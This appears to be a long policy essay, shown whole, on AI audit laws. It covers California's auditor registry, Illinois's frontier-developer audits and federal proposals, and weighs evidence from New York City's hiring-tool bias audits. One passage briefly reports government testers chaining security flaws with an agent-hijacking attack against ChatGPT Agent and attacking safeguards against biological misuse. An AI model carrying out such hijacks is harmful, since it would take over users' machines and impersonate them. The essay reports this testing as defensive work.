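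The first test is circular, because the act doesn't define "audit". Suppose a consultancy checks whether the vendor of the ranking tool has the controls that some state law requires, and sells this as a "readiness review". If the label decided the matter, any firm could escape the act by renaming its service, so a court would have good reason to look at the work. But a court that looked only at the work might also apply the act to a law firm that interviews the vendor's staff and advises on whether the vendor's controls satisfy the law, which hardly anyone would call an audit.

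The other two tests establish what is audited and, roughly, against what criteria. The act leaves independence, competence and reporting out of the definition and imposes them as duties on the auditor. This is sensible because, if independence were part of the definition, a firm with a conflict of interest could argue that its work wasn't a covered AI audit and that the conflict-of-interest rules therefore didn't apply.

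The act creates another problem by defining an "AI auditor" as someone who assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party". Here "third party" seems to mean the client, although auditors normally use the term for the outside examiner. A vendor's compliance team works for the vendor, so it seems unable to register. Yet the ban applies to any person who conducts a covered AI audit. Read literally, the act would prohibit the team from auditing the vendor's own compliance. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and the Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, could clarify the rule by regulation. Until it does, a cautious vendor has a reason to call the same work a "compliance review".

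### Would a benchmark firm have to register?

Suppose the employer hires a benchmark firm to run the ranking tool on 1,000 applications and report its accuracy. The firm is an AI auditor under the act because it assesses an AI system for somebody else. But its work isn't a covered AI audit, because it measures the tool's accuracy rather than the vendor's controls, and the employer wants to know how well the tool works regardless of what state law requires.

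The firm therefore doesn't have to register, even if it advertises the test as an "independent AI audit". AB 1405 doesn't reserve the word "audit" for registered auditors.

The answer changes if state law requires what the firm tests. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of several audit bills by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Suppose a youth charity hires the benchmark firm to check whether one operator complies. The firm sends the operator's chatbot 500 messages from imaginary teenagers in distress and counts how many replies follow the protocol.

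The protocol is a process implemented for an AI system, and state law makes it necessary, so this work passes the second and third tests. If the firm and the charity agreed on a pass mark beforehand, it is hard to deny that the work is an audit too. The firm's engineers would probably need to register, even if they did the same work as for any other benchmark.

Legislators considered a definition of a covered AI audit that would have applied to more benchmark firms. The marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) include an August version about whether a system met "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law, and a firm can measure reliability directly with a benchmark. The final definition, which AB 1405 and SB 813 now share, is about the controls around the system instead.

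A more thorough examination can also fall outside the act. The outside auditor in the earlier example checked whether the vendor tested every update and whether a named manager could stop a release, but those criteria came from her agreement with the vendor. A ban on discrimination doesn't obviously make any particular testing procedure necessary, so the act might not cover her audit. A lawyer could argue that nobody can reliably obey such a ban without some way of detecting discrimination. The act doesn't specify how strictly to read "necessary".

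### How the 2025 draft differed

In 2025 the bill applied only to an audit "conducted pursuant to any state statute that requires an audit" by an independent third party. This was much easier to apply, since an auditor only had to look up whether a statute required the audit. The difficulty was that there might have been nothing to regulate. The legislature's own analysis in August 2026 noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent third-party AI audits. (The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, pointed out that state law did require audits of some public-sector systems.)

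The final act also covers voluntary audits. A vendor that chooses to have an outsider check the controls that state law requires must use a registered auditor.

The final rules on conflicts of interest are looser than the 2025 draft's in some respects. The draft forbade an auditor to take a job with the auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit, whereas the act forbids it only during the audit. The draft also barred auditors from having any financial interest in the auditee besides their fee, and the act bars only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity. But legislators also added useful rules that require auditors to disclose the limits of their work and forbid them to review what they built themselves.

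### What the auditor has to report

The auditor must give the auditee a report that contains:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate;
- whether the auditee has put in place and followed its own internal safety standards, as far as they fall within the scope;
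- the limitations of the audit, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the act's requirements.

The item on limitations may be the most valuable, because reports on AI models have often left out how much access the examiners had. For example, if the vendor of the ranking tool had refused to hand over its server logs, the auditor would have to say so.

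But the act only requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee, a term it doesn't define. When a customer pays for the audit, the auditee is presumably still the company being audited, so the customer needs a contract to be sure of getting a copy. The auditor doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state, so the act does little to prevent opinion shopping. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would at least help anyone investigating a complaint later.

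The act doesn't prescribe a set of verdicts or a level of assurance either.

### Independence and the fee

An auditor may not examine a system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. This rule has no time limit, so a consultancy that wrote a vendor's testing procedure could never audit that procedure. A benchmark firm that ran the vendor's legally required tests could never audit those tests either.

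This rule can conflict with the duty to suggest remedies. Suppose the auditor reports that the vendor needs a way to stop untested weekend releases and describes one in detail. If the vendor adopts her design, she may be auditing her own work the following year. A careful auditor will state what the new control has to achieve and leave the vendor to design it.

The act also bars people working on an audit from looking for a job with the auditee until they have finished. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The team must collectively have the knowledge and skills to do the work competently.

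The act states that "reasonable compensation" for the audit is not by itself a forbidden interest. Without this provision, an auditee could hardly pay for its own audit, since the fee is a financial relationship. The provision doesn't address the concern that auditors go easy on clients who might hire them again. But because of the words "by itself", compensation could still count as a forbidden interest when combined with other facts. A firm that earned 80% of its revenue from one vendor, for example, would have a hard time arguing that the money couldn't affect its judgement.

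The act treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the profession's standards for ethics and attestation. They also meet its reporting rules if their report covers the same subjects.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the registry, after giving notice and a chance to put things right, and can refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who report violations.

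### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a more selective status than registration. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The company being assessed may not control the IVO. The IVO may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

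Despite its name, an IVO doesn't have to verify compliance with anything. It might instead evaluate risk, for example by estimating how likely the ranking tool is to disadvantage disabled applicants, without comparing that estimate with a legal requirement. The act states that an IVO can register without conducting audits of legal compliance.

Nobody has to hire an assessor either. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An early draft would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit about harm from AI but doesn't decide it. This weaker protection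 gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment, but also less reason to look for an assessor who approves everybody.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that could affect its independence. The act doesn't require it to give them its findings about any AI system.

### Illinois and the largest developers

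The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes audits compulsory. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond similar laws in California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must hire a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet this description, whichever is later. The vendor of the ranking tool is far too small to be covered, but the company whose language model it uses might be large enough.

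The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarize for the state its assessments of risk from using models internally, and avoid materially misleading statements about any of these matters.

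The Illinois General Assembly set different rules for evaluation. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the report on each new model must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently report that it had involved none and still comply.

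The reporting duties, by contrast, require the developer itself to provide information. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

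Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of its ability to plan biological attacks. An outside evaluator runs the test, the model scores 15%, and the developer summarises the result in its public report. The auditor checks whether the developer used the test it had promised, applied its own threshold and described the result accurately. She doesn't need to run the test, and she could conclude that the developer complied even if 20% is a reckless threshold.

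The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, because those rules are in Section 15. A developer that hid an accident could therefore get a good audit report, though the auditor might discover the accident while checking the developer's incident response, which the framework must describe. Yet Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires independent audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

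The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain the audit methods and list any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

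This is the closest of the 2026 laws to requiring a full audit. It specifies the criteria, an independent and competent examiner, access to evidence and a public conclusion. Its weakest part is probably the requirement that the auditor follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors have standards with that name, but frontier AI auditors haven't yet agreed on any. The first auditors may also have little to examine, because the duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement, 1 January 2028.

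A developer that skips an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first offence and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their level 2 audit, which is reasonably serious, would cost $1 million or more, so the maximum penalty for a first offence might be no more than the cost of the audit. The bad publicity would presumably hurt the developer more than the fine.

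### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year.

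The shared name is confusing because the federal IVOs would be compulsory auditors with government licences, while California's are voluntary assessors. The federal IVOs would also do more than Illinois's auditors, since they would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate as well as check compliance. An auditor who found the 20% threshold reckless would therefore be expected to object. The Center would receive the results, refer some cases to the Attorney General and discipline IVOs that broke the rules.

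Anthropic published its own proposal in the same month. Independent evaluators would examine a developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report, then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the report's main claims. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer had behaved during the review. METR did not have this freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could block some of its conclusions about the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory testing and auditing.

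In September, when he signed the California laws, Newsom was still calling on the federal government to pass national regulations.

| Law or proposal | Who must undergo an examination | What the examiner looks at | Who must receive the findings | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB 1405, California | Nobody, but covered audits need a registered auditor | Controls necessary for complying with state law | The auditee | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
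| SB 813, California | Nobody | Risks of an AI system | Not specified | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Compliance with Section 10 of the act | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | The federal Center | Twice a year; discussion draft of June 2026 |

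### The objection that registration is premature

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, they described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent" and argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. In their view, an auditor should not only be a third party but also hold a credential, answer for misconduct and follow clear standards that companies, courts and the public can use to judge the report.

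The Business Software Alliance objected instead that different AI risks called for different remedies, and that legislators were choosing audits before they had identified the problem. It preferred impact assessments, which more companies already use.

Supporters replied that the lack of an auditing profession was the reason to act. The committee drew this conclusion from the Chamber's own letter, because the main obstacle seemed to be that nobody had decided who could conduct audits or how to hold auditors accountable. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, expected companies to need auditors under forthcoming rules and thought a public list would help those that had never hired one. Anthropic, an AI developer that may itself be audited, supported registration as a way to increase the number of qualified organisations.

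Legislators also cited a 2024 KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective practice for ensuring ethical AI use. The survey isn't strong evidence, because KPMG sells audits and the leaders may have understood "audit" in very different ways.

The objection is right about technical standards. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they can legally carry out audits where none exist. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards. The Chamber objected to that too. It argued that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field AI affects, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. Legislators later dropped the commission. The agency must now consider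 existing standards and consult working groups, but neither act requires anyone to write a standard for AI audits.

The objection is much weaker against the rest of AB 1405. An auditor can disclose that the vendor withheld its logs, or turn down a job reviewing her own work, without an agreed method for measuring bias. These rules would be useful even if the standards took another ten years, and the delay until 2029 gives standards bodies some time.

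The bigger danger may be that buyers mistake registration for approval. To register, an auditor must submit information about itself and its methods and pay a fee, but the act doesn't require an exam. The agency's website must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. Advertisements for covered AI audits must display the auditor's registration number, but the act doesn't require them to include this statement.

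## Whether audits deliver more than routine checks

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 (LL 144) has required employers to get an outside audit of some hiring tools every year. Researchers have studied who publishes these audits, what the audits contain and what the auditors think of the work, so LL 144 is the best place to look for evidence on whether compulsory AI audits achieve anything.

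### New York City's bias audit

LL 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor each year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so

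Impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The men's ratio is 1, because they are the most-selected group. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. She doesn't have to look at age or disability. A ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths rule, but LL 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool.

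When a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This works badly for the invented ranking tool. If 310 of its 600 male applicants and 190 of its 400 female applicants score above the median, the rates are 52% and 48%, and the impact ratio is 0.92. An employer that interviews only the top 100 would still select women at 0.77 times the rate of men, but the published audit would not show this.

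A bias audit meets only some of the five conditions for a full audit. The auditor must be a third party with no financial stake in the outcome, and the employer must publish a summary. But the city prescribed a formula without a pass mark, so the auditor has no standard to judge the tool against and can finish without concluding anything about it. She needs no particular qualification. Cen and Alur point out that she also decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether she should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

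At its most basic, the bias audit is an independent test. The vendor's engineers were not independent, but they came closer to an audit in one respect, because they compared the same kind of ratio with a threshold of 0.8.

### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

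The other 95% may not have been breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions, and two employers with the same tool can reach different answers. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, or may have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. They also had Consumer Reports email the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, which is a real effect of the law, but nobody knows whether its human recruiters were any fairer.

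The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors who spoke to the same research group said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This may be sensible for the client, because the fine for a single continuing violation can't exceed $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published ratio of 0.6 could cost far more. If employers mainly publish favourable audits, the published ratios can't show whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

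### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every LL 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with nine low ratios out of 386, because the samples were different and a single audit can include 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations).

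In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can make the reported ratio badly wrong. Suppose another 40 people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 24 out of 120, or 20%, and its ratio to the men's rate would be 0.50. If the tool selected all 40, the women's rate would be 64 out of 120, or 53%, and the ratio would be 1.33. The auditor would report 0.75 either way. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

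In 16% of the reports, the audit used invented test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores gave no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from many employers, so an employer could rely on an audit that included little or none of its own data.

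The auditors knew about many of these problems. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. Several had trouble getting data because the vendor held it, while the law placed duties only on the employer. One said it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. Another had a client that didn't record applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit and called it independent.

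The interviewees saw some benefits. One said the audits had made clients think about responsible AI and write down what their systems did. Some clients who had been "frugal" with data provided all of it once the first results suggested a problem. These effects are believable, but most of the interviewees sold audits or related services and had an interest in finding them useful.

### The state's review of enforcement

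The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City had enforced LL 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

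Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts LL 144 audits, give more details in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The potential problems the Comptroller found concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One test caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential problems. It may have become stricter since then. In November 2026, WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, after increases in its funding and staff.

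The department's routine check found one problem, while a closer examination of the same companies' audits found 17. This is some evidence that closer examination finds more, though the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and the staff were checking documents, not the hiring tools themselves.

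### Testing without the label

Government institutes have had clearer successes with tests they don't call audits. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could have taken control of that computer and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

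Anthropic published a similar account that month. Both institutes had tested several versions of its safeguards, some before release. One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones possible.

These testers were experts at attacking AI systems, and the companies gave them access that ordinary users don't have, including to model versions without some of the usual safeguards. They had no power to stop a release, and they could recognise a serious flaw without a pass mark. We know about the results mainly from the companies, which may have left out less flattering ones. The flaws were fairly cheap to fix, and fixing them made the products better. A company might respond much less favourably to a tester who concluded that it should cancel a release.

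The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can check a developer's safety conclusions using a different method and can provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Assessors can offer these benefits whether or not their work is called an audit.

Access similarly affected research on pymetrics, a company that uses online games to decide which applicants to recommend to employers. The company's own researchers had pooled the results for all jobs and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny. In an audit that pymetrics funded, academics had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid ratios that low.

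For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues then obtained records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, made between 2018 and 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics couldn't edit or veto the research. They also found nothing alarming in the pooled data. The tool had recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

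They then looked at each position separately, in line with US guidelines on discrimination. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The ratio of 0.75 in the earlier example wouldn't count, because with only 180 applicants it could easily be due to chance. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had an adverse impact on them.

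Pooling can hide this because differences in opposite directions cancel out, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains. Imagine that 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
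| Finance | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

An auditor following LL 144 may report only the pooled figure. The company's own engineers could have found the problem in finance by sorting the data by job. So an audit doesn't necessarily find more than a routine check, and someone with full records and a better question can find more than either. Independence still mattered, because engineers who had found the problem might not have been allowed to publish it. The data are also incomplete, because about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race.

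### Objections about scope, payment, standards and expiry

Some critics think an audit under a law like LL 144 is too narrow to be worth much. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, argues that LL 144 was probably too limited to change what employers do. More generally, it warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies better than the public.

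One response is to make audits broader. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to cover more groups of people, and BABL AI's criteria show that an auditor can examine governance as well as ratios. But a broad audit can still leave out important harms. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that, according to a CDT paper, the AI industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

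Even a well-chosen scope won't help if nobody has to act on the findings. Bogen said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under LL 144, for example, an employer can publish a very low ratio and do nothing about it. I find this a more serious problem than the narrow scope. A law that required employers to fix or explain a low ratio might achieve more with the same simple calculation.

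One objection to audits is that auditors will go easy on the companies that choose and pay them. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Later they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

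The danger the objection raises is therefore real, but the experiment shows that better rules can make third-party audits work. Since the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the central fund contributed. Financial regulation goes less far than the experiment did. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets companies keep paying their auditors, but bars the auditors from selling them certain other services. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed did sell other services to the companies they helped with LL 144, and two said this work paid better than helping with audits. Government institutes avoid the problem because taxpayers fund them, but they usually depend on companies for access.

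A third objection is that auditors can't do consistent work without agreed standards. For example, LL 144's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors who apply this formula inconsistently are unlikely to agree on whether a company's safety culture is adequate.

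But useful work can begin before there are standards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presented the institute's methods as a starting point for discussion, not as firm recommendations, yet its testers later found weaknesses. Standards don't guarantee good work either. Financial auditors have detailed ones, yet US inspectors reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. They could identify these failures only because they had standards to check the work against, and nobody can yet do the same for AI audits. This is a good reason to write standards, though whether to register auditors before standards exist is a separate dispute.

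Finally, an audit's findings may no longer apply after the vendor changes the model. Many LL 144 audits don't identify the version of the tool, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the cause was a different tool or different applicants. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

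Auditors can deal with part of this by attaching an audit card that gives the version and an expiry condition. They can also check whether the vendor reliably tests every update. That finding should stay useful for longer than a single ratio, but it depends on the vendor's engineers continuing to run their routine tests, which they can do far more often than any auditor could visit. Routine checks are better on this point, and the auditor's contribution is to make sure they happen.

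### The comparison nobody has made

No published study compares what routine checks and a full audit find in the same AI system. The pymetrics research comes closest, but it compared different analyses of the company's recommendations, none of which was a full audit. The Comptroller's review compared two checks of audit reports. We also don't know whether LL 144 has reduced discrimination, how many serious faults AI auditors miss, or how often a favourable audit persuades an employer to buy a bad tool.

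Kim and colleagues define the effectiveness of an assurance method as how far one can show that using it causes the desired results. A study of effectiveness in this sense might take 200 hiring tools whose vendors already test them, choose 100 at random for a full audit, and follow all 200 for a year. The researchers would need their own records of how applicants fared, because counting only the faults that auditors reported would make the audited tools look worse. They should also count the costs, since an audit that finds two extra faults for $300,000 may be worse value than hiring another engineer.

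Experiments like this are possible in other fields. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. Audits had a real advantage over this more informal check, but Olken could measure it because engineers could dig up part of a road and estimate what it should have cost. Nobody can measure so directly whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

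Vendors may not volunteer for a lottery that decides who gets audited, because half of them would feel they had lost. A regulator phasing in compulsory audits could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which companies go first and comparing them with those still waiting.
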